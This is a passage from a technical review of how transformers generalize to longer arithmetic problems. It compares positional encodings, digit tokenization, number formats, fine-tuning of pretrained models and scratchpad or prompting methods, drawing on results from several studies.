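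Huang and colleagues justify their penalty on position-based attention partly by noting that standard random initialization tends to keep such attention weak in wide networks. A pretrained network no longer has those random weights, and it already has working parts that a network trained from scratch would have to learn. Veitsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 to copy forwards strengthened its existing induction heads, while fine-tuning it to copy backwards strengthened heads that look up the preceding token. A program that would be long if written from scratch may need only a small change in a network that already contains most of it. Pretraining can also make length generalization harder if it leaves a strong habit that works on the short training sums but fails on long ones.

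The theory also makes assumptions about training. Huang and colleagues assume a learner that fits every input up to a known length, and Zhou and colleagues' conjecture applies to models trained almost to perfection on the task. Fine-tuning can come close to both conditions, at least for the examples in the fine-tuning set. A prompted model meets neither, because it wasn't trained to completion on addition alone and the length of the longest sum in its training data is unknown. This may be why the theory matched the fine-tuned GPT-2 much better than the prompted Llama and Qwen models, although the experiments also used different models and lengths.

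The theorem covers learned absolute positions and NoPE, but most current language models use RoPE, for which the evidence is only experimental. The theorem's predictions for arithmetic also treat each digit as a separate symbol. In a model that groups digits in threes, putting a hint letter before every digit also forces the tokenizer to split the number into single digits, and this splitting alone could explain any gain in accuracy. An experimenter could test this by comparing matching letters with unrelated ones, which would split the digits in the same way without showing which of them belong together.

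## Adding the fixes to models that are already trained

The most direct way to learn whether a fix still works after pretraining is to test it on the same problems in a model trained from scratch and in a pretrained one. Yang and colleagues come closest to doing this. They trained small models with different positional encodings, tokenizers and number formats, then made some of the same changes to Llama-3.1-8B while fine-tuning it. Most of the changes helped the small models, but none of those tried in Llama clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. However, the two sets of results measure different things, because the small models were tested on numbers longer than any in their training data and Llama probably was not.

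### The fixes in models trained from scratch

Yang and colleagues trained networks with the Llama 3.1 architecture and 0.1, 0.9 or 3 billion weights. Each network learned a single task from up to ten million examples of each length, and most trained on numbers of one to eight digits.

The comparison of positional encodings used only the smallest model size. Beyond eight digits, NoPE and ALiBi did better than RoPE on all four tasks tested, including whole-number and decimal addition. The RoPE model went from nearly 100% on eight-digit sums to 0% on nine-digit sums. Its answers were off by about one digit in length on average, usually too short, and only about half of the digits were right.

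Yang and colleagues think RoPE makes it easy to learn a rule tied to input length, such as a maximum answer length. As evidence, they point out that RoPE learns fastest when data are scarce. After one million training examples, the RoPE model got 97% of the digits right in eight-digit sums, compared with 78% for NoPE and 23% for ALiBi. Their explanation would account for both RoPE's quick learning at the trained lengths and its failure just beyond them.

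Pretrained models fail differently on long sums. Answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 usually have about the right number of digits, but more of those digits are wrong as the sums get longer. Llama-3.1 also uses RoPE, so the encoding alone doesn't make answers too short. The eight-digit limit in the small model's training data probably matters too.

Yang and colleagues compared one-, two- and three-digit tokens, aligned by place value, in models with 0.9 billion weights. Single digits worked best, especially on longer numbers, and three-digit tokens did badly even at the trained lengths. Since the tokens were aligned, the mismatch that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 can't explain these results. A likelier reason is that adding two three-digit tokens with a possible carry involves two million possible cases, compared with 200 for single digits. Splitting numbers at random into tokens of varying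 length helped on longer sums but did worse than single digits.

The difference was smaller in larger models. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, did as well with two-digit tokens as with single digits. With three-digit tokens it began to generalize to longer sums, though less well. Longer tokens had no advantage at any model size.

Reversal, zero padding and the two together all beat the ordinary format on longer sums, by similar amounts. Yang and colleagues conclude that reversal and padding both help mainly by aligning the digits. The two numbers in a sum often differ in length, and reversal puts the units digit at the start of each. Reversal also makes carries simpler, but Yang and colleagues consider this benefit minor because a carry seldom depends on more than the next column or two.

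That is plausible for random sums. A model that writes the leading digit first and looks two columns ahead would get about 97% of random nine-digit sums right. But random sums contain few long carries, which are where reversal helped in the 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues.

### Why index hints hurt

The results for index hints conflict most clearly with earlier work. The table shows exact-match accuracy for models with 0.1 billion weights trained on numbers of up to eight digits.

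| Format | Addition, 9 digits | Addition, 10 digits | Multiplication, 9 digits | Multiplication, 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 32% | 13% | 4% |
| Ordinary with hints | 41% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Reversed | 100% | 80% | 43% | 13% |
| Reversed with hints | 93% | 6% | 0% | 2% |

These scores conflict with the comparison of encodings, in which a RoPE model fell to 0% at nine digits, even though these experiments also use RoPE by default. Some other part of the setup must have differed, so only comparisons within the table are safe. Hints lowered accuracy on addition in every case but made almost no difference to choosing the larger of two numbers, where every format scored at least 97%.

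In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, every encoding failed beyond the training range without hints. Yang and colleagues suggest that model size and training range explain the difference, though they leave the question open. The earlier models had 25 million weights and trained on up to 40 digits, which may have made the pattern too hard to learn without hints, so the models came to rely on them. A larger model trained on shorter sums could learn to align the digits by itself. As evidence, Yang and colleagues note that the earlier models did acceptably without hints when trained on only ten digits.

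The explanation accounts for hints being unnecessary, but not for accuracy falling from 80% to 6%. The markers may cause the fall. Yang and colleagues describe a hint as the index of the digit's position. If the count always starts from the same index, sums of up to eight digits never contain the tenth marker, because their answers have at most nine digits. Ten-digit sums always need it, and accuracy with reversed digits and hints falls from 93% to 6% at that length. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each training sum at a random point in the sequence of markers. Testing fixed and random starting points in the same model would show whether this is the reason.

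### Fine-tuning Llama 3.1

For the pretrained half of the study, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of all 41 tasks in their benchmark, which range from addition to rounding and counting digits. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W when r is small. Here r was 128 and α was 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in this model, A and B together have one-sixteenth as many adjustable numbers as W.

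Ordinary fine-tuning worked well on many tasks. After 800 steps, the model matched or beat GPT-4o at adding decimals, dividing and finding the larger of two numbers. Yang and colleagues infer that too little variety in the training data, rather than too little capacity, had held the original model back on these tasks. The model improved less on tasks about individual digits, which are difficult for stronger models too. When asked for the digit at a given position in a number of 61 to 100 digits, GPT-4o was right only about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

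They then fine-tuned versions of Llama with a changed encoding, tokenizer or number format. Exact match on integer addition was as follows:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits | 15–20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not fine-tuned | 95% | 38% | 6% | 2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 65% | 12% | 1% |
| NoPE | 67% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-digit tokens | 93% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
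| Single-digit tokens, reversed | 40% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| NoPE, single-digit tokens, reversed | 89% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| NoPE, single-digit tokens, reversed and padded | 87% | 34% | 5% | 2% |

Even ordinary fine-tuning helped mainly at five to eight digits. At nine to fourteen digits, it doubled accuracy, but only to 12%, while the original model reached 10% with five solved examples in its prompt.

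Removing RoPE hurt performance most at five digits and above. Without RoPE's rotation, the model computes each attention score as if the two tokens were at the same position, but its weights were trained with the rotation. It has to relearn how to locate digits before it can add.

Single-digit tokens did much less harm, lowering accuracy by only two points at one to four digits and six points at five to eight, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This is a good result, because Llama-3's three-digit tokenizer never splits a number into several single digits in a row. At five to eight digits, the single-digit version also beat the original model by 21 points, which contradicts a broader statement by Yang and colleagues that no modified version equalled the original. But the same change greatly reduced accuracy on decimals, to 33% at one to four digits, compared with 96% after ordinary fine-tuning.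 Accuracy was almost the same at five to eight digits (30%), so the problem with decimals seems to have little to do with length.

The effect of reversal is harder to interpret. Reversing the numbers lowered the single-digit model's accuracy on the shortest sums from 93% to 40%, but a model with reversed numbers, single-digit tokens and no positional encoding scored 89%. The drop to 40% looks like interference from pretraining, in which numbers almost always appeared in the usual order. However, if reversed digits were simply incompatible with what Llama had learned, the model without positional encoding should have failed as well.

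Perhaps removing RoPE disabled the old way of adding, and fine-tuning then built a new one that suited reversed digits, while the model with RoPE was left with two conflicting methods. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because it has no version with NoPE and single-digit tokens in the usual order. It also gives only one figure per version, with no measure of how much runs vary, so a single bad run could account for the 40%.

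### Disruption or failed extrapolation?

Yang and colleagues generated 100,000 fine-tuning examples "for each digit and each task", which implies that the training data included sums of every length they tested, up to 20 digits. A score of 0% at 15 to 20 digits therefore means that the model didn't learn to add numbers of that length during fine-tuning. These results don't measure performance beyond the training range, so they don't show that the fixes fail to produce length generalization in pretrained models. In the small models, by contrast, every result above eight digits tests extrapolation.

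The Llama experiment is better evidence of disruption. The harm is clearest at one to four digits, where the original model scored 95% and the modified versions scored 67% or 40%. The modifications damaged an ability the model already had, and the fine-tuning was not enough to restore it.

More training might have restored it. Ordinary fine-tuning took 800 steps, spread across 41 tasks. Yang and colleagues report trying various settings for the modified models and keeping the version with the lowest validation loss, but they don't say how long each one trained. Their small models trained for much longer. At the batch size they used, the examples with four to eight digits alone would take nearly 200,000 steps, all on one task. If the modified Llama models trained for about 800 steps, they had very little chance to learn a new way of finding digits.

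Low-rank updates may also have been too restrictive. LoRA works well when a task needs a modest adjustment to what a network already does, but removing the positional encoding affects attention in every layer. Training all the weights would show whether the restriction mattered, but it would risk damaging the model's other abilities, a serious drawback if the goal is a general language model that can add.

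The table of Llama results also omits index hints, FIRE and Abacus, the methods behind the longest extrapolation in small models. The only new positional treatment it includes is NoPE, which removes positional information without replacing it. A place-value encoding could add the missing information and leave RoPE as it is. The results therefore support only the narrow conclusion that brief fine-tuning did not repair the disruption caused by these particular changes. They are weak evidence for the stronger claim by Yang and colleagues that improving a trained model may require ideas beyond the existing techniques.

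### Fine-tuning with a known limit

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) come closer to testing extrapolation in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They ask whether a finite set of examples can ever establish that a model has learned a rule. As part of their evidence, they fine-tuned six pretrained models on sums up to a fixed length and tested them on operands one to four digits longer. They trained all the weights rather than a low-rank correction, using 50,000 sums for each model and 10 to 30 passes through them. Each score in the table below is an average over three runs.

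"Plain" means ordinary fine-tuning on text. The other methods add information about the numbers.

| Model | Longest operands in fine-tuning | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Plain | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column-state | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | Plain | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
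| OPT-125M | 6 digits | Column-state | 100.0% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Plain | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Column-state | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Auxiliary | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Auxiliary | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
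| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus-style | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Auxiliary | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

A prompted language model's accuracy usually declines gradually with length. After plain fine-tuning with a sharp upper limit on length, accuracy collapses just beyond that limit, much as it does in models trained from scratch. Llama-3.2-1B falls from 94% to 0.1% within two digits, and even the larger Lucie-7B falls from 99% to 14%. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't protect a model from abrupt failure. This makes it more plausible that prompted models decline gradually partly because long sums become rarer in their training data but never stop at a fixed length.

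The table has no scores for the models before fine-tuning. Some might already have been able to add a few of the longer numbers, in which case plain fine-tuning would have removed an ability as well as failing to extend one. Comparing methods on the same model is safer, because both versions started from the same pretrained weights.

### A separate component for columns

The column-state method gives the three smallest models a new way to read and write numbers. It replaces each number in the prompt with a special token and computes a vector from the number's value x. The main part of this vector consists of pairs of waves:

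cos(2π|x|/T), sin(2π|x|/T)

The values of T are successive powers of ten. For the number 358, the pair with T = 10 depends only on the final 8, the pair with T = 100 depends on 58, and so on. The vector also includes the number's sign and approximate size.

A separate decoder produces the answer, starting with the units digit. It also receives each operand as a list of digits in the same order, so 358 becomes 8, 5, 3 and 467 becomes 7, 6, 4, with each digit labeled by column and operand. The method combines reversal, single digits and place-value labels in one component, much as the successful recipes for small models do.

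The new component raised accuracy to nearly 60% at one or two digits past the training limit, but accuracy was below 2% at three or four digits past it. The scores are almost the same for all three models, although their plain versions differ greatly. At the trained lengths, plain GPT-2 small scored 30% and plain SmolLM-135M scored 95%. The new component probably does most of the addition, because we would expect some of that difference to remain if the pretrained networks contributed much.

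Barman and colleagues caution against viewing the component as a frozen calculator attached to a language model, because they trained it together with the rest of the network. However, joint training doesn't establish that the pretrained weights contributed. Attaching the same component to a network with random weights would test this. For now, the column-state result is good evidence that explicit columns help, but weak evidence that a pretrained model can learn to use them.

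### Adding information without replacing the text

For the larger models, Barman and colleagues used an auxiliary method that leaves the text in place. Wherever a token belongs to a number x, they add the number's vector to the token's own:

e′ = e + g · num(x)

Here e is the token's pretrained vector, num(x) is the vector computed from the number's value, and g is a learned weight that controls how much of num(x) to add. The model still writes its answers as ordinary text. During training, it also has extra outputs that predict features such as the answer's length and carries, but it doesn't use these outputs when answering test problems.

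The method helped all three models tested, but by very different amounts. One or two digits past the limit, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 0% to 73%, while Lucie-7B, with more than ten times as many weights, rose from 14% to 34%, so size is not the deciding factor. Tokenization may partly explain Llama-3.2-1B's smaller gain. Unlike Qwen, which reads single digits, Llama groups digits in threes, so operands of up to 15 digits take at most five tokens, and a sixteenth digit requires a sixth token that no operand in fine-tuning had. But the models also differ in training and in the lengths they were fine-tuned on, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tokenization.

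The number vectors may also be limited, because the largest T is 10¹² by default, which covers only the last twelve digits. Unless Barman and colleagues extended this range for the larger models, the vector for a 20-digit number describes its first eight digits only through the number's approximate size. The text tokens still contain those digits, but the vector gives the model less information about them.

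To see what the auxiliary training changed inside Llama-3.2-1B, Barman and colleagues trained linear probes on sums of numbers below 1,000. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's internal activity. In the plain fine-tuned model, probes identified the last digits of the two operands with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. After auxiliary training, they identified the last digit of the sum with 85% accuracy.

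The model's accuracy on longer sums still collapsed within four digits of the limit. Better internal information about numbers is evidently not enough for length generalization. Barman and colleagues add that the probes don't fully establish whether the model fails to represent long numbers or fails to add them. The probes used only short numbers, so they can't show what happens inside the model on a 19-digit sum.

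### Abacus in a pretrained model

The most encouraging result comes from giving Qwen3-0.6B an encoding modelled on Abacus. One or two digits past the longest trained length, it matched the auxiliary method at 73%. Three or four digits past, it scored 34%, compared with 10% for the auxiliary method and 0% for plain fine-tuning. It was less accurate than the auxiliary method at the trained lengths, so choosing between them by accuracy at those lengths would favour the method that extrapolates less well.

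This is direct evidence that a positional fix can extend the range of a pretrained model. It also fits the pattern in small models, where helping a model find the right column matters more for long sums than making the calculation easier. The encoding only aligns the columns and, as Barman and colleagues point out, contains no procedure for carrying. The model has to learn the rest from examples.

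The gain is still tiny compared with that of models trained from scratch with Abacus, which could solve sums of up to 120 digits after training on at most 20. Qwen, trained with the same 20-digit maximum, lost most of its accuracy by 24 digits.

Pretraining could be responsible, since what Qwen had already learned may interfere with the new position information. But Qwen was also trained on only 50,000 sums, whereas Zhou and colleagues, for example, used 30 million to reach 100 digits with FIRE. The original Abacus also depends on reversed numbers and random starting points, and an adaptation that omitted either would probably extrapolate much less. To separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of these differences, an experimenter would have to train a randomly initialized copy of Qwen on the same 50,000 sums with the same encoding.

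The results from Qwen and Llama-3.1 suggest that adding information to a pretrained model is safer than removing what it already uses. The auxiliary and Abacus-style methods supply extra vectors, and accuracy rose at every length tested. Yang and colleagues removed the positional encoding or changed the tokens and digit order, and accuracy usually fell. The column-state method is a partial exception because it replaces the text of each number but also adds its own decoder. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the models, the amount of training and the use of LoRA.

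### Positions that depend on the text

Abacus needs a separate rule for finding the numbers in a text. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes TAPE, a method that instead lets the network adjust its own position information as it processes the text. TAPE is designed to be added to pretrained models.

In a standard transformer, a token's position information doesn't depend on the content of the surrounding text. In 358 + 467, this information identifies the 8 as the third token but not as a units digit. TAPE gives each token a set of position vectors alongside its ordinary vector, and every layer updates both. Since the update can draw on the content of other tokens, the network could in principle use the plus sign to turn "third token" into "units digit". That would serve the same purpose as Abacus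 without a hand-written rule, and would address the problem Cho and colleagues left open of discovering which tokens belong together.

The attention score between tokens i and j becomes

αᵢⱼ = Σₘ qᵢₘᵀ φ(eᵢₘ eⱼₘᵀ) kⱼₘ

where q and k are the query and key, divided into blocks numbered m, e stands for the position vectors, and φ is a function that turns their products into a weighting. The score depends on position only through these products, which don't change if the same rotation is applied to all the position vectors. RoPE has a similar property, and it keeps positions relative. Zhu and colleagues also require the layer updates to respect such rotations, so that positions remain relative as they change from layer to layer.

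The initial position vectors are RoPE's values. This suits a pretrained model that already uses RoPE, because fine-tuning can start from position information the network has already learned to use. Removing RoPE from Llama left fine-tuning without that starting point.

Zhu and colleagues report that their encoding, TAPE, does better than existing encodings on arithmetic and that it also succeeds in fine-tuned language models. In their summary, however, they connect the fine-tuning with retrieving a hidden passkey from a long text and list arithmetic separately. These claims give reason to try TAPE on long sums in a pretrained model, but they don't establish that it would help. Passkey retrieval requires a model to find and copy a piece of text, while a long sum requires it to find a new pair of digits at every step, and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

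## Scratchpads: trained, fine-tuned and prompted

Positional encodings, number formats and index hints help a model find or combine digits, but the model still has to compute each digit of the answer in a single pass through its layers. A scratchpad spreads the work over many passes, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers have trained small models on scratchpads, fine-tuned pretrained models on them and put worked examples in prompts. In 2022, prompted models could apply a written method to much longer problems than those in the prompt, while models fine-tuned on written steps mostly failed just beyond the lengths they had trained on.

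### A sum written out

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, proposed the scratchpad as a way to get long calculations out of ordinary transformers. In their format for addition, each line repeats the digits that are still to be added, followed by a comma, the part of the answer found so far and the current carry, marked C. For 358 + 467, the model writes the lines on the left:

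| Scratchpad | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 5 8 + 4 6 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with no carry yet |
| 3 5 + 4 6 , 5 C: 1 | 8 + 7 = 15: write 5, carry 1 |
| 3 + 4 , 2 5 C: 1 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12: write 2, carry 1 |
| , 8 2 5 C: 0 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8: write 8, carry 0 |
| 0 8 2 5 | The last carry goes in front |

It then gives the answer, 825. A direct answer has to begin with the 8, which can depend on all six digits of the problem. In the scratchpad, no symbol depends on more than two digits and a carry, and most symbols are copied from the line above. Nye and colleagues list three further advantages: the model does more computation on longer problems, it can read the carry from the text instead of holding it in its internal activity, and writing a definite digit at each step should keep small internal errors from building up.

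The price is length. If "C:" counts as one symbol, the scratchpad for two n-digit numbers has

1.5n² + 6.5n + 4

symbols. That is 37 symbols for three digits, 734 for twenty and more than 15,000 for a hundred. Nearly all of them have to be right. If errors were independent and every one were fatal, a model that wanted to get 90% of its sums right could afford about one error in 7,000 symbols at twenty digits, and one in 150,000 at a hundred.

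Scratchpads also create a new length problem. A model trained on sums of up to eight digits sees scratchpads of at most 152 symbols in training, but a ten-digit sum needs 219. The lines are also longer, so the digit to copy is further back, and the model has to write more lines before it stops. Finding the right digit in the line above can be harder, even though the arithmetic within each step is not.

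### Training from scratch

Plain scratchpads did little to improve length generalization in small models. The NanoGPT models that Lee and colleagues trained on fully worked sums dropped a digit when the numbers got longer. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, list several other studies with similar results and suspect that the problem is copying. Each line of a scratchpad is the previous line with a small change, so a model that can't copy strings longer than those in its training data can't use the method on longer numbers, even if it adds single digits well.

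Their remedy has two parts. The first is a scratchpad modelled on a Turing machine, an idealized computer that works through a tape of symbols and changes one symbol at a time. Each step copies the whole "tape" and makes one small edit. In their compact notation, the letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits now being added, and the brackets hold the carry and the answer so far. The running example becomes

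358+467|35i+46h(1,5)|3f+4g(1,25)|d+e(0,825)|825

Here i and h are the 8 and the 7, which add up to 15, so the brackets hold a carry of 1 and a 5. At the next step the 8 and the 7 are gone, and the model marks the 5 and the 6. It never has to count to the third digit from the right, because the digits it needs are always the last ones left.

The second part is an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took from earlier work on copying. Like FIRE, it adds a bias b to the attention score between the token at position i and an earlier token at position j:

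b(i, j) = 0 if j > i − m, and −∞ otherwise

A bias of −∞ reduces the attention weight to zero, so the head can attend only to the m nearest tokens. In the version that worked best, six of the model's sixteen heads have this restriction, with m running from 1 to 6. The other ten have no positional encoding and can attend to any earlier token.

This combination probably suits copying because it lets a model recognize a place in a number by the digits around it. The digit 7 may occur ten times in a hundred-digit number, but the chance that any six-digit run occurs twice in a random number of that length is only about 0.4%, so a run is a much better marker. The local heads can collect the run and the unrestricted heads can look for the same run in the previous step, however long the number is.

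Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights on numbers of 2 to 50 digits, and it got 98% of 100-digit sums right. They also tested other encodings with the same scratchpad, and direct answers without it, but the significant extrapolation came from combining Hard-ALiBi with the scratchpad. Results on long sums still varied a good deal between five sets of starting weights, though less than in the FIRE experiments by Zhou and colleagues in 2024. The FIRE recipe extended the training length by a larger factor and needed no scratchpad, but its format suits only addition. The Turing-machine format fits any step-by-step procedure, and Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a transformer can in principle execute it.

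The copying format also means the model doesn't have to handle long inputs. The full scratchpad for a 100-digit sum is roughly 15,000 tokens long, but the model uses at most the latest 500. That is enough because each step contains everything the next one needs, and even at 100 digits a step takes only about 200 tokens.

Scratchpads for other tasks seem to depend on position in the same way. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones. The models used a scratchpad, trained on strings of 10 to 40 bits, and were tested on strings of up to 200. Keeping the scratchpad but replacing the position scheme, which is related to position coupling, made length generalization significantly worse.

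Without such help, a scratchpad can fail completely on longer numbers. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small networks (about 10.6 million weights, not counting the token vectors) on worked problems with numbers of up to three digits. After 50,000 steps, the main model got 510 of 514 such sums right, but none of 486 sums of two four-digit numbers. A second architecture, which sends each token through a few of several specialized subnetworks, did the same.

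The design of this scratchpad makes the failure unsurprising. A worked sum looks like this:

482 + 357 = 400 + 300 + 80 + 50 + 2 + 7 = 700 + 130 + 9 = 839

The scratchpad has no step that the model can simply repeat for another column. Hundreds, tens and units each have their own terms, and a four-digit operand needs a term such as 4000 that no training operand produced. Kasliwal acknowledges that the GPT-2 tokenizer adds to the difficulty, because it turns many two- and three-digit numbers into single tokens but splits four-digit numbers irregularly. The result also comes from a single random seed per architecture, and the models aren't strictly from-scratch, because they trained on Wikipedia text before they saw any arithmetic. The zero score therefore applies to this training setup and is weak evidence about scratchpads in general.

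Kasliwal's division experiments suggest that a scratchpad helps only if each step is small enough for the model to carry out. With a scratchpad that guessed large parts of the quotient at once, the main model solved 1 of 25 division problems after 100,000 training steps. A second model, which used school long division to find one digit at a time, solved 14 of 25 after 30,000 training steps. Both runs used a staged curriculum, though not an identical one. On a larger test with one-digit divisors, the second model scored 87%.

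### Fine-tuning on written steps

Scratchpads helped in the first experiments with pretrained models. Nye and colleagues took language models of 2 million to 1 billion weights, pretrained on web pages and dialogue, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add with a scratchpad, but even the largest failed to learn without one. On nine- and ten-digit sums, the models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size, while those without one failed completely.

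That suggested that scale and scratchpads together might solve the problem. A year later, Anil and colleagues tested both over a wider range of lengths and found that neither was enough. They used parity and a second task, in which the model reads a short Python program of true-or-false assignments and gives the value of the last variable. Neither task involves adding numbers, but parity has the same structure as a chain of carries, because each step needs only the next bit and the result so far.

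They first fine-tuned models from Google's LaMDA family, with 244 million to 64 billion weights, to answer directly. For parity, the models trained on strings of up to about 20 bits and were tested on strings of up to 40. For the programs, they trained on lengths of 3 to 8 and were tested on lengths of up to 19. All the models, from the smallest to the largest, were nearly perfect at the trained lengths and got rapidly worse beyond them.

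Anil and colleagues ruled out position as an explanation in one experiment by fixing every string at 30 bits and varying only the number of ones. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, a model was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. They conclude that the model had learned to count the ones all at once and match each count to an answer, instead of going through the string and updating a running result. A position encoding that handles longer inputs can't correct this.

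Fine-tuning on scratchpads gave much the same pattern, with good results at the trained lengths and poor ones beyond, even though a scratchpad should rule out the shortcut by making the model write down the running result after every bit. Anil and colleagues found that on strings longer than those in training, the model already made mistakes in the early steps, which it handled without trouble on short strings. The fifth step of a 40-bit problem requires the same calculation as the fifth step of a 15-bit problem, so the model had evidently not learned a way to find the fifth bit that still worked when the string was 25 bits longer.

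They also tried padding the problem and the scratchpad so that short and long problems had the same number of tokens and the relevant bit was always at a familiar distance. This helped, but significant problems remained. They concluded that the main cause was distractors, the irrelevant bits around the relevant one. Zhou, Alon and colleagues described the same weakness in models performing addition.

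The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nye and colleagues tested models one or two digits past the training limit of eight, while Anil and colleagues roughly doubled the length. A model whose accuracy falls quickly with length can still score well just past its training range. Nye and colleagues also found that larger models extrapolated better, but not that they succeeded at every length, and later researchers have described this extrapolation as modest.

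Yang and colleagues returned to scratchpad fine-tuning with a more recent model. Their main experiments asked for direct answers, but they also trained Llama-3.1-8B on what they call a rule-following chain of thought. The model receives code or pseudocode for the task and learns to execute it line by line, writing out the result of each operation. This table compares it with Llama fine-tuned to answer directly and with GPT-4o, which also answered directly:

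| Task | Digits | Llama, rule-following | Llama, direct | GPT-4o, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding decimals | 6 | 100% | 79% | 66% |
| Multiplying fractions | 3 | 88% | 20% | 20% |
| Larger of two numbers in scientific notation | 40 | 100% | 98% | 36% |
| Remainder after division | 6 | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| Remainder after division | 7 | 43% | 5% | 0% |

Of the changes Yang and colleagues made to Llama, only this one clearly worked, and the gains were large. It still has limits, since accuracy on the remainder task fell by more than a third with one extra digit.

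This method is also slow and uses many tokens. Yang and colleagues limited the model to 2,000 tokens in training and testing, which was enough for products of 12-digit whole numbers but only for sums of 6-digit decimals or 3-digit fractions. Sums of whole numbers fit at 20 digits, the benchmark's maximum for that task. The model took 5.6 seconds per problem, about 17 times as long as answering directly with similar memory use. Yang and colleagues consider this too slow for an operation that may be a small part of a larger problem, such as reading a financial report.

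The experiment shows that a pretrained model can learn to execute a long procedure accurately, at least when the procedure is in its context. It doesn't settle whether scratchpad fine-tuning extrapolates, because training and testing had the same token limit and the reported scores don't separate lengths seen in training from new ones.

### Worked examples in a prompt

Anil and colleagues got their most surprising result from prompting. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin that starts heads up and that people in turn either flip or leave alone. Without fine-tuning, they prompted a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model with a few short solved examples that showed the state of the coin after each person. From examples of about four flips, the model could produce a correct scratchpad for 20 flips, and its accuracy at that length was well above chance. The same model did poorly without a scratchpad.

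They tested every combination of fine-tuning, prompting with solved examples and scratchpads. Their own summary of the results is qualitative:

| Technique | Trained or shown lengths | Longer problems | Better with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near perfect | Poor | No |
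| Prompting and scratchpad | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Near perfect | Near perfect on one task only | Yes |

The fourth and fifth rows differ in format as well as method, so the method alone may not explain the difference in results. The fine-tuned parity models read bare ones and zeros. The coin story numbers every step and names a different person in each, as in "(4) Then Williams flips." A model can find its place by the number or name, much as it can find a digit by its index hint. Anil and colleagues wrote the story this way to draw on the model's knowledge of English, but they may also have removed the search among identical bits that the fine-tuned models failed at.

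Anil and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the coin problem itself. Ordinary scratchpad fine-tuning improved on the original model at short lengths but made it worse at the longest ones. Fine-tuning on problems preceded by solved examples improved it at all lengths, and the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the scratchpad grew. On the Python programs, fine-tuning failed on longer problems with or without solved examples. Anil and colleagues suggest that the original model's ability explains this difference. LaMDA could already follow long coin stories when prompted, so fine-tuning only had to improve an existing skill. It was poor at the programs, so it had to learn the skill from short examples and picked up the usual shortcuts.

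### Spelling out the rule

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, applied prompting to addition and found that accuracy was extremely low when they used the scratchpad of Nye and colleagues as a prompt. They attributed this to ambiguity in the examples. An example such as 182 + 376 shows a carry of 0 from the units and a carry of 1 from the tens, but not why. A model might infer that a column carries when its digits add to more than 9, or that the second column always carries. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples rules out the second reading, which three examples in a prompt may leave open.

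Their algorithmic prompts state the length of each number and give the full calculation for every column, including how the carry follows from the sum. Each step also copies the remaining digits of both numbers, so the digit the model needs is always the last in the list and the model never has to count to find, say, the seventh. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues later used the same technique in a trained model.

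The model was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on computer code. The prompt contained three worked sums with answers of up to five digits, and the test covered answers of up to 19 digits, where the model began to run out of its 8,000 tokens of context. At 19 digits, accuracy was 90.5% with the algorithmic prompt and 9.5% with ordinary solved examples that showed no working. For subtraction at 14 digits, it was 65.6% and 16.7%. On parity, the algorithmic prompt used examples of up to 8 bits, and accuracy was 95% at 20 bits and still around 80% at 30. With ordinary examples, accuracy was no better than chance after about 5 bits.

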